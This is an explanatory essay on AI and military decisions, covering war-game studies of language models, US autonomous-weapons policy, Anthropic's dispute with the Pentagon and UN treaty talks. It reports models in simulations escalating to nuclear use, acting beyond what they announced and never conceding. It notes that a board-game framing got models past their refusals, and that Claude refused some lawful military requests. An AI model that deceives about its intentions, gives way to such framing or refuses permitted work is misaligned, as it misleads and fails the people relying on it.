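Researchers have tried to find out what general AI models would recommend in a crisis. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment. In each game, a single model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, and each country chose from 27 actions, from peace talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, ran ten games for each combination of model and starting situation, and told the models that their actions would have real consequences.

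All five models escalated at first, sometimes very suddenly. In games that started peacefully, GPT-3.5 took almost 600 actions per game and used nuclear weapons in 0.21% of them, an average of 1.2 times per game. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did not use them in any scenario. GPT-4-Base, which had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm, used nuclear weapons in about 7% of its actions. It once justified an attack with "We have it! Let's use it."

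The difference between the models suggests that training matters a great deal, and instructions matter too. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of the experiment with one small model. Asking it to think privately about ways to de-escalate cut its average escalation score by 57%. Lowering its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, cut the score by 48%. The de-escalation prompt also reduced the model's nuclear actions from an average of 0.08 per country to zero. However, 0.08 is only about six actions over ten games with eight countries each, and they may have clustered in one or two games.

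Elbaum and Panter concluded that calls to restrict these models were premature, but that seems too strong for a test of one model in one scenario. If a few dozen words can calm a model, a few dozen others could presumably make it more aggressive, and whoever writes its instructions would influence every officer who asks it for advice.

A newer experiment, described in *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), used much stronger models. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The action didn't have to match the announcement. In 95% of the 21 games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which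 target the enemy's homeland. Three games reached all-out nuclear war.

The models sometimes escalated far beyond what they had announced. Once Claude's actions reached the nuclear range, most of them exceeded its stated intention. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing badly.

GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Against the other models, it won none of its four games without a deadline and six of its eight games with one. A model that seems cautious in ordinary testing may therefore behave very differently when it faces certain defeat by a fixed date.

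Accidents complicate the results. The game had a 5–15% chance of replacing a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and 86% of games had at least one accident. Payne's main text attributes two of the three all-out wars to accidents, although some of his footnotes describe them as choices. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a forum post whose title plays on that ratio, questions how he designed and interpreted the accidents. Three wars are too few for the ratio to mean much, and some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too. Reports of the study also differed on what happened in 95% of games. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) gave that figure for threats, while the paper gives it both for threats by both sides and for actual tactical use.

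### Would real commands behave like this?

The rules of these games reward escalation. In Payne's, the side that chose the more aggressive action gained territory, and enough territory won the game. Using nuclear weapons weakened a country's forces, but the game had no civilians to lose or voters to answer to. A human player who wanted to win might also have escalated. Payne did not run the same game with people, so the results don't show whether the models were more reckless than a president would be.

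The deadline results have a similar weakness. Real leaders have to live in the world after a strike, but in a game with a known last turn, nobody can retaliate afterwards, so the main reason for restraint disappears. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) goes further by asking nine models for a single move in the final round of a game in which only their own side has nuclear weapons, and launching them destroys the opponent and wins.

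Fictional framing also gets around the models' refusals. Several of the nine models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine played when the same decision was a move in a board game. A model used by an army might therefore refuse to help in a real crisis but recommend a strike in an exercise that officers use to prepare for one.

Few of the experiments include people for comparison, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared models with human experts in the same US–China war game. The models and the humans agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion between players or just state a team's decisions, which should not matter to a sound adviser.

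Models' answers also change with wording and language. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites work in which models made different decisions after researchers reworded a crisis prompt or ran it again. It also reports that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese than in English. This inconsistency is a reason to distrust any single percentage, whether alarming or reassuring. It would also be a weakness in a crisis adviser, since two staff officers could ask the same question and get opposite answers.

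*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. The war games can't verify this either, but they can reveal behaviour worth checking for. Payne notes that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, so their most likely role is to assess a crisis and draft options for people. The most relevant result may then be the lack of concessions, because a president choosing from a model's options may not notice that giving ground was also possible.

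## What do national rules and company contracts require today?

National rules and company contracts can protect human judgment in a single strike, for instance by making sure that the operator understands what the weapon will do. They can also require several people to consent before anyone uses force at all. Nearly all existing rules are about judgment, and the few that require several people's consent are easy to get around.

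### What the American directive demands

The most detailed public policy is probably the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive doesn't define "appropriate". A 2018 US government paper called the term flexible, because the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. People must make informed decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but they don't have to steer it or approve each shot. A commander who picks a stretch of sea, checks it for civilian ships and releases an autonomous weapon there for an hour may well have exercised enough judgment.

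Other requirements are more concrete. The department must test each weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who tries to fool it. Operators must be trained and have controls they can understand, and lawyers must review the weapon. These requirements protect judgment in a single strike, but the directive doesn't set a minimum crew or limit how many weapons one operator may launch, so the same standard applies regardless of the number.

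The directive does not ban autonomous weapons either. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy, and the 2023 revision didn't add it. The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to advise on reviews, but Breaking Defense (2023) reported that it imposed no major new limits.

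### Who has to say yes

The directive requires several people's consent only in its senior review. Senior reviewers must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding.

| Decision | Who must agree |
|---|---|
| Begin formal development | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Put the weapon into use | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman |
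| Skip the reviews because of urgent military need | Deputy Secretary of Defense, if any one of these four officials asks |
| Launch the weapon | No minimum number |

If each of the four officials independently has a 30% chance of rejecting a dangerous weapon, the chance that at least one rejects it is 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%. A waiver reduces that to 30%, because only the Deputy Secretary decides. The real protection is weaker in both cases, because a president can replace all of these officials. They also approve a type of weapon, possibly years before anyone launches it, and have no say over a particular attack.

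Many weapons don't need the senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the department intends them to work as autonomous ones
- autonomous weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles and ships, or deployed uncrewed ones against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and the targets are objects
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects.

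Phalanx, the Navy gun that shoots down incoming missiles, is exempt from the review under the exception for defensive weapons. A drone that attacks a truck its pilot has selected is also exempt. Harpy, which searches for radars to attack, would need the review if the US wanted to buy it.

The word "intended" in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons leaves room for disagreement. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate autonomously, and only doctrine and policy limit armies to using them semi-autonomously. Its example is Anduril's Altius drones, which can recognise and track targets and coordinate their attacks. The company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still made the final decision to attack. The directive forbids commanders to use or modify a weapon outside its approved category,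 but the rule works only if they follow orders.

The directive doesn't cover mines or cyber weapons at all, and Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that it doesn't apply to the CIA, which has used armed drones.

### Has the policy changed since 2023?

The directive does not seem to have changed in 2025, and it is unclear whether it changed in 2026. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days from 5 June to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

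Congress may know more than the public. The 2024 defence act requires the defence secretary to report and explain any change to the directive to the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The 2025 act requires yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the 2026 act requires notice of any waiver. These laws mean more people would notice a bad decision, but none of them requires Congress to consent to a weapon. To stop one, lawmakers would have to cut off the money or pass another law.

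More rules may follow. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a Senate panel's approval of rules on AI and autonomous weapons in July. The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would also create a command for robotic and autonomous systems, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. As of October, it was unclear whether that provision would survive.

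On 30 September, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered preparations for an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for the project (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The command could build expertise in testing and training. It might also put machines that now belong to separate services under one commander, which would make it a more valuable target for a plotter.

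Military doctrine has changed faster than the directive. In April 2026, the Pentagon revised its guidance on choosing targets without announcing it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a new chapter on future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that future wars may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. That can be consistent with the chapter, which is about the future. But if people monitored attacks instead of approving them, a strike would go ahead unless someone stopped it.

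Existing rules are also weaker in practice. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials on four projects said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects are a small sample, and some were at an early stage. Staffing is stronger evidence, because the office that helps teach these principles had permission to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled only three of the posts by February 2026.

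Another memo, which covers weapons used against drones, made it harder for officials to reject requests. It gives lawyers 10 days to complete a review once they have the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a central task force. That is reasonable for shooting down drones, where delay can kill people and a mistake usually destroys only a machine. The same procedure would discourage the objections that a review is meant to produce if it were used for weapons that attack people.

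### A declaration without enforcement

In February 2023 the United States also published a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which more than 50 states had endorsed by late 2024. They promised, among other things, to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to train people about automation bias, and to keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers weapons and also decision-support software, which might mislead a commander and which Directive 3000.09 mostly leaves out.

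But the declaration is not legally binding, and nobody inspects whether states comply. An early version committed states to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions, but the final version dropped that commitment. The United States does not appear to have withdrawn its endorsement, though in February 2026 it declined to join a similar statement of principles at a summit on military AI in Spain. Like the directive, the declaration mainly protects human judgment in individual uses of force. Senior oversight adds a few people who could object, but each state chooses who they are.

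Trump's June order also replaced a more detailed national policy, rescinding a 2024 memorandum by President Biden and guidance that barred agencies from using AI to take humans out of the loop in the president's nuclear decisions. A similar principle remains in law because Congress had written it into the 2025 defence act. That principle protects the president's decision but doesn't require anyone else to agree with it.

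### What other governments require

Britain says it has no fully autonomous weapons and doesn't intend to develop any. Its 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, which is about as flexible as the American wording. Israel has published no comparable directive. It relies on the existing laws of war and on human judgment, which some officers say was very limited in Gaza.

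Russia accepts in principle that people should control weapons but wants each state to decide how. After launch, nobody could contact the drones that struck Zaporizhzhia, which suggests that Russia's position may require little human control.

China has supported a ban on a very narrow class of weapons. In a 2022 paper for the CCW, it called a weapon unacceptable if it is lethal, acts without human control for its whole task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. These five conditions seem meant to apply together, so a weapon with an off switch would fall outside the ban. China's requirements for its own forces are much harder to establish from public documents.

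Ukraine officially leaves the decision to strike to a human, but in early 2023 Mykhailo Fedorov, now the defence minister, called fully autonomous killer drones a logical and inevitable next step. The Ukrainian case against stricter limits is that they would be too dangerous for a country under Russian attack. Russia jams the radio links that a pilot needs to approve a strike at the last moment, has more soldiers, and would not follow the same rule. A country that gave up autonomous weapons on its own might lose more people and territory.

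I think the argument from jamming is strong against requiring a person to approve every strike, especially strikes on Shaheds or on military vehicles far from any civilians. It is much weaker against requiring several people to authorise the launch of a thousand drones, because they could do that before takeoff, while every radio works. Commanders already plan large raids in advance, though extra approvals could still cause delay or leaks.

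None of these governments publishes a rule on how many people must agree before a force of autonomous weapons can act.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic tried to set a stricter limit by contract. It won a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 and was the first leading AI company to put its models on classified government networks. Its terms barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the terms to permit "all lawful uses" instead.

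Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February 2026 that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI was not reliable enough for them. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in using AI for weapons that operate without human involvement, and that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions.

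If we take both statements at face value, the two sides disagreed mainly about who would decide how the military could use Claude later, and very little about what it should do with Claude that year. "All lawful uses" is also a loose limit on autonomous weapons, because no American law bans them outright. Directive 3000.09 is the department's own policy, which it can rewrite.

On 27 February, Trump and Hegseth announced on social media that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that Hegseth formally declared on 3 March that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", and that the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in department work. Anthropic was reportedly the first American company to receive this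 label (Thubron, *Anthropic just lost another round in its fight with the Pentagon*).

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. The laws define a supply chain risk differently, which explains why the courts reached opposite results.

The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled that a supplier enforcing its contract in good faith did not fit that definition, and set the designation aside. She wrote that the government had acted from "a desire to make a public example out of Anthropic", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

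The other law covers "any person" who might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" how it works. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld that designation two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the law did not require a bad motive. The majority also rejected the claim that the government was punishing Anthropic for its speech. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

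The department's concern had some basis. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports from the court record that Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages about violence. The article is an opinion piece and confuses the dissenting judge with the author of the majority opinion. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work but kept its two restrictions. An army can reasonably want to know beforehand which lawful tasks its software will refuse, but the department could have bought a different model without labelling Anthropic a security risk.

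Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided, so the Pentagon's ban remained in force.

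### What the other AI companies accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work within hours of the ban on Anthropic. It accepted use for "all lawful purposes" and published part of the contract, which barred the department from using its models to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. This restriction resembles Anthropic's limit but depends partly on policy that the department writes, and the current directive requires human judgment without requiring a person to approve each attack. OpenAI replied that the contract referred to the rules as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen it. It also said that its models would run only in the cloud, under its own safety systems, and not on board weapons.

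Elon Musk's xAI had accepted all lawful uses before the ban, and Google reportedly agreed to similar terms that spring. The companies have not published the full contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much protection the remaining clauses give.

The June order makes it harder for a company to keep any control over a model after selling it. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that troops depend on or prevent its use. As far as the law allows, they must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against this policy, though they can grant waivers for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. OpenAI's safety systems could conflict with the order if they ever blocked a military request.

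### Can a supplier stop an army?

When Anthropic refused, the Pentagon lost a model that officials valued, but other companies could supply a similar service. Suppliers can block a use only if every capable one refuses. If four suppliers each had an independent 80% chance of refusing, all four would refuse only 41% of the time. If punishing one company cut each supplier's chance to 50%, that would fall to 6%. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes a brief in which seventeen former officials warned of this effect. They argued that no company could keep its safety commitments if any safeguard the department disliked might lead to a designation.

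The limit that Anthropic defended also did not cover the whole danger. It applied to fully autonomous weapons, but the US military could use Claude to support decisions in the war on Iran. An officer could have approved a false target proposed by a model without breaking that term. The contract protected human judgment in a single strike only while the person in the loop exercised it, and did not require the military to keep more people involved.

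Anthropic turned a private negotiation into a public argument and two court cases, so far more people learned what the military had asked for. A supplier can be useful in this way even if it can do little to block such requests.

There is also a good case for denying companies an off switch. The satellite speed cap in Ukraine showed how much damage a supplier can do. A chief executive who could disable an army's AI in a crisis would have power that a plotter inside a company would want. The June order removes that danger, but it also removes a supplier's last chance to interrupt an illegal attack by its own government. It leaves the decision entirely to the chain of command, which offers little protection if the illegal orders come from the top.

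The appeals court's ruling matters most for models that refuse on their own, because reliable refusal could do much to prevent a massacre. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, which exclude massacres. But a model can judge whether a strike is lawful only from what its users tell it, so one trained to be careful would sometimes refuse legitimate work, as Claude apparently did. Under the majority's reading, the training behind those refusals can count as manipulation even if the company has good motives and is open about them. The ruling therefore gives companies that want military contracts a reason to train their models to refuse less.

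## Why is there still no treaty on autonomous weapons?

A treaty could bind rival armies at the same time, which no national policy or company contract can do. States have discussed one since 2013. In November 2026 they agreed to keep working on an "instrument" until 2028, without deciding whether it will be legally binding.

### Thirteen years of meetings

A group of charities launched the Stop Killer Robots campaign in April 2013. That November, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) agreed to hold an informal meeting of experts. After three years of such meetings, the parties set up the Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. In 2019 the group agreed on guiding principles, which affirm that international law applies to autonomous weapons but don't ban any.

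The group then had to give the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 a report on possible rules, but its members couldn't agree on one (Digital Watch, *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS’ work*, 2021). In 2023 the parties gave it a more concrete task, to "formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument" without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so states that wanted a treaty and states that opposed one could work on the same text.

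The experts met for 30 days over the next three years. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, reports that one of the most debated issues in September 2025 was the word "identify". The draft covered weapons that "select and engage" a target, and some states succeeded in adding "identify". The annual meeting of all the parties that autumn lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Delegations skipped the general debate and adopted the report.

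### One objection is enough

The CCW has 128 parties and takes decisions by consensus, so a proposal fails if a single state objects. The same few states tend to object, and it hardly matters how many others are in favour. In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. WILPF (2026), a women's peace organisation, reported that the number had passed 70 by the following March, after a group of African states joined the call, but one objection could still block a decision.

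States can join a consensus while disagreeing about what the text means. According to a United Nations transcript from 4 September 2026, a few hours before the experts adopted their report, Turkey's delegate said that Turkey would join the consensus on the understanding that the references to control did not create a new legal standard, that "must" only restated obligations Turkey already had, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. This allowed Turkey to accept the whole text without accepting any new duty.

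There is still a decent argument for consensus. South Korea told a preparatory meeting that all the major states had to take part for the work to be practical, and India and Japan also valued the military powers' participation. A rule that Russia and the United States had rejected would not bind two of the armies most likely to break it. But consensus also lets those two governments demand changes to the rule.

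### What the experts adopted

The report that the group adopted overnight on 4–5 September is much weaker than the drafts. The Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling text* (2025), the chair's draft from that December, would have prohibited using autonomous weapons that:

- cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or can't comply with the laws of war for some other reason
- have effects that people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires
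- attack civilians.

States would also have refrained from making, storing or transferring weapons that couldn't be used lawfully, apart from the few needed for training and developing countermeasures.

Most of this is already law. Armies may not attack civilians with any weapon, and banning weapons that can't be used lawfully is nearly a tautology. The rule on effects is more substantive. If a drone's software mistakes so many harmless objects for propane tanks that the drone usually hits the wrong thing, nobody can anticipate where it will strike, and using it would be unlawful even if its operators meant to hit a propane tank.

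The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It said states should ensure this by running the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person making the legal assessments. They should also limit the types of targets, the duration, the area and the number of attacks a weapon can make by itself. The weapon shouldn't be able to change its mission significantly without human involvement, and it should have an off switch or a self-destruct mechanism.

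None of these measures requires anyone to approve a strike. An officer could meet all of them by releasing a drone over a marked stretch of front for an hour, with a limit of one attack and a self-destruct timer. In his September summary, the group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, said that the adopted text still specified how people exercise control. Italy's delegate added that they could exercise it "directly or indirectly".

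The table compares the drafts with what delegations and campaigners said about the final text.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Adopted in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | November 2024: no use without it | Necessary for complying with the law |
| Predictability and reliability | July 2026: required | Removed |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | December 2025: none that are significant without a person | Left for later talks |
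| Design and development | December 2025: the rules apply | References removed |
| Ethics | December 2025: commanders should consider it | Removed |
| Which law applies | International law as a whole | Only the laws of war |

The first row comes from Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, and most of the right-hand column comes from Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* also reported that the United States wanted flexibility on how people exercise judgment. Predictability was missing from the December draft, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* recorded complaints about the omission in January. It had returned by July but was gone again in September.

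It is unclear from these accounts whether the limits on duration, area and number of attacks were kept. Panama regretted that practical guidance on applying human control had been dropped, which suggests that at least some of the limits were dropped too.

Human Rights Watch nevertheless thought the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Austria agreed, although its delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. By then 76 states wanted to negotiate, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, a majority.

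### A vote that nobody could block

The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so a few states can't block a resolution, but its resolutions on weapons aren't binding. In October 2026 its First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved a resolution calling for negotiations. The Red Cross said 163 states voted in favour, according to Anews, which didn't report the number against.

Opposition in earlier years was small but growing. In 2024 the full Assembly passed a similar resolution by 166 votes to 3, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. In 2025 the committee's resolution received 156 votes in favour, and the United States, which had supported the 2024 resolution, joined Russia in voting no. Stop Killer Robots (2025) quotes the 2025 resolution as asking CCW parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiation", wording that a cautious government could easily support.

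The Assembly also hosted consultations in New York in May 2025, which were open to states outside the CCW and covered more than the laws of war. In *Preserving human control over the use of force* (2025), the ICRC's president asked delegates what would happen if armed groups or police forces got hold of these weapons.

A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023. It covers all military uses of AI, including the decision-support software that the CCW leaves aside. The second summit, in Seoul in 2024, produced a "Blueprint for Action" that called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. About 60 states endorsed it, but China did not. Fewer than half of the countries at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, endorsed its principles, and neither the United States nor China did. The summits show that a forum can cover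 more topics if its documents aren't binding, but it may still fail to win the support of the states that matter most.

### Five days in November

The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Four days earlier, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) had called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol to the CCW. Protocols are treaties attached to the convention, and one of them bans blinding lasers. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiating a binding instrument.

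Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reported that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. LB.ua, a Ukrainian news site citing the Guardian, reported that Russia had dragged out the talks. It also listed Ukraine among the states that supported a protocol or would accept one. Ukraine's position is some evidence against the claim that a country under attack can't accept any limits, though Ukraine may have expected Russia to block the protocol anyway.

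The last dispute at the UN talks was over whether to say that countries would "negotiate" a pact. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations refused to accept "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". Thöni and Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, also used the word "elaborate".

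The verb in a mandate probably matters less than whether the mandate specifies a convention. In 2019 the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and five years later there was one. The new CCW mandate leaves the legal form open. The experts will spend 2027 and 2028 writing an instrument on how the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, along with other possible measures, and will recommend in 2028 what legal form the instrument should take. This still goes further than the 2023 mandate, which covered only elements of an instrument.

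Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding treaty was still open. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross said states had missed an opportunity. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were complying with the existing convention. Stop Killer Robots complained that delegates had shut observers out of many discussions, Anews reported.

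The states that refused to negotiate in 2026 can presumably refuse a binding protocol in 2028. Even if they don't, a CCW protocol takes effect only six months after 20 states have ratified it, and it binds only the states that accept it. The ban on blinding lasers was adopted in 1995 and took effect almost three years later. At the same speed, a protocol on autonomous weapons adopted at the end of 2028 would take effect in the second half of 2031.

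### May a machine target people?

In its August paper, the ICRC asked for two rules that the July draft lacked. One would ban autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. The other would limit the targets of all other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and warships.

The first rule is based on how quickly a person's legal status can change. A soldier who is badly wounded or surrenders is immediately protected, but may still match the weapon's profile of a soldier. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons wouldn't risk killing these soldiers. The second rule applies the same reasoning to objects. Unlike a warship, a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops is a lawful target during the trip and a civilian object again afterwards, and a machine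 that looks for buses can't distinguish the two cases.

These rules would allow most older autonomous weapons. Phalanx attacks missiles, Harpy attacks military radars, and interceptor drones attack Shaheds, so all three would remain legal. The rules would ban the Russian drones that looked for propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia and the Ukrainian quadcopters sent toward Bakhmut with orders to destroy everything they encountered.

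Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that people can be meaningfully accountable for a weapon only if they have meaningful control over it. If a drone kills a family, a court might convict neither its programmer, who never heard of the attack, nor the officer who launched it, who may not have foreseen the deaths.

An army facing infantry assaults under heavy jamming would object that soldiers are the targets it needs to hit. But the ICRC's rules would still let it use terminal guidance, because a pilot has already chosen the soldier. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers the last 500 metres in 18 seconds. The soldier could surrender in that time, but the risk is far smaller than with a drone that searches for an hour.

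### Is the existing law enough?

Russia's delegate told the preparatory meeting in September that he saw no convincing argument for new preventive restrictions, and that each state should decide how to keep human control. The United States was more constructive in tone and wanted several more years of work on how existing rules apply, with expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice, according to the same United Nations transcript. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states live in "different security realities". An earlier United Nations paper recorded a similar split: some delegations were satisfied with existing law, while others wanted a moratorium until a treaty exists.

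The case against a new treaty is stronger than campaigners tend to admit. The laws of war already forbid attacking civilians, attacking indiscriminately and causing excessive civilian harm, whatever the weapon. Those laws didn't stop Russian drone operators from hunting civilians around Kherson, so it is hard to see what another treaty would have added. Rules written for the drones of 2026 may also be a poor fit for those of 2031.

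However, existing law mostly judges an attack after it has happened, based on what the commander knew and intended. A specific rule can make the weapon itself unlawful, so nobody has to prove the commander's state of mind. Existing law also doesn't specify how far ahead of a strike a person may make the necessary judgments, or how many strikes one judgment can cover. Each government decides this for itself, which is why Austria's delegate warned of a "myriad of national approaches". This matters most to armies that try to follow the law, since neither existing law nor a new rule does much to restrain those that don't.

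### Would machines spare more civilians?

Russia also claimed that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm under the laws of war. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made a careful version of this argument in 2010. He argued that soldiers kill civilians out of fear, anger, revenge or exhaustion. A robot is subject to none of these, and since it doesn't need to protect itself, it can wait to fire until it is sure of its target. Arkin thought robots might eventually behave better than people do, though not perfectly.

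He pointed to a survey of American troops in Iraq, in which only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. The history of Reserve Police Battalion 101 also supports his argument, because a machine feels neither peer pressure nor hatred.

Whether an autonomous weapon spares civilians depends on who sets it up, though. The commanders of the Kherson operators could have given a drone a target profile that matched civilians. Arkin's argument therefore works only for an army that wants to obey the law but fails to.

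Even for the well-meaning army, fewer mistakes per strike may not mean fewer deaths. Suppose crews carry out 100 strikes, and 10 of them hit civilians by mistake. Software then halves the error rate to 5%, but it saves so much time that the army carries out 400 strikes, and 20 of them hit civilians. Whether this would happen depends on how many targets the army has been unable to reach, and the long queue of names that officers described in Gaza suggests there could be many.

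There is little direct evidence on either side. Rob Lee has described Russian drones that produce many false positives, which counts against the current generation, but nobody has published a fair comparison with human pilots flying over similar terrain.

### Leaving the CCW

States reached a similar deadlock over landmines. In 1996 the CCW's parties could agree only on modest limits, so Canada invited the countries that wanted a complete ban to Ottawa. They had a treaty 14 months later, and it now has more than 160 parties. Recorded casualties from mines and unexploded munitions fell from over 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, although clearance work and the end of several wars also contributed. The United States, Russia, China and India never joined, but the stigma the ban attached to mines seems to have influenced some armies outside the treaty for years.

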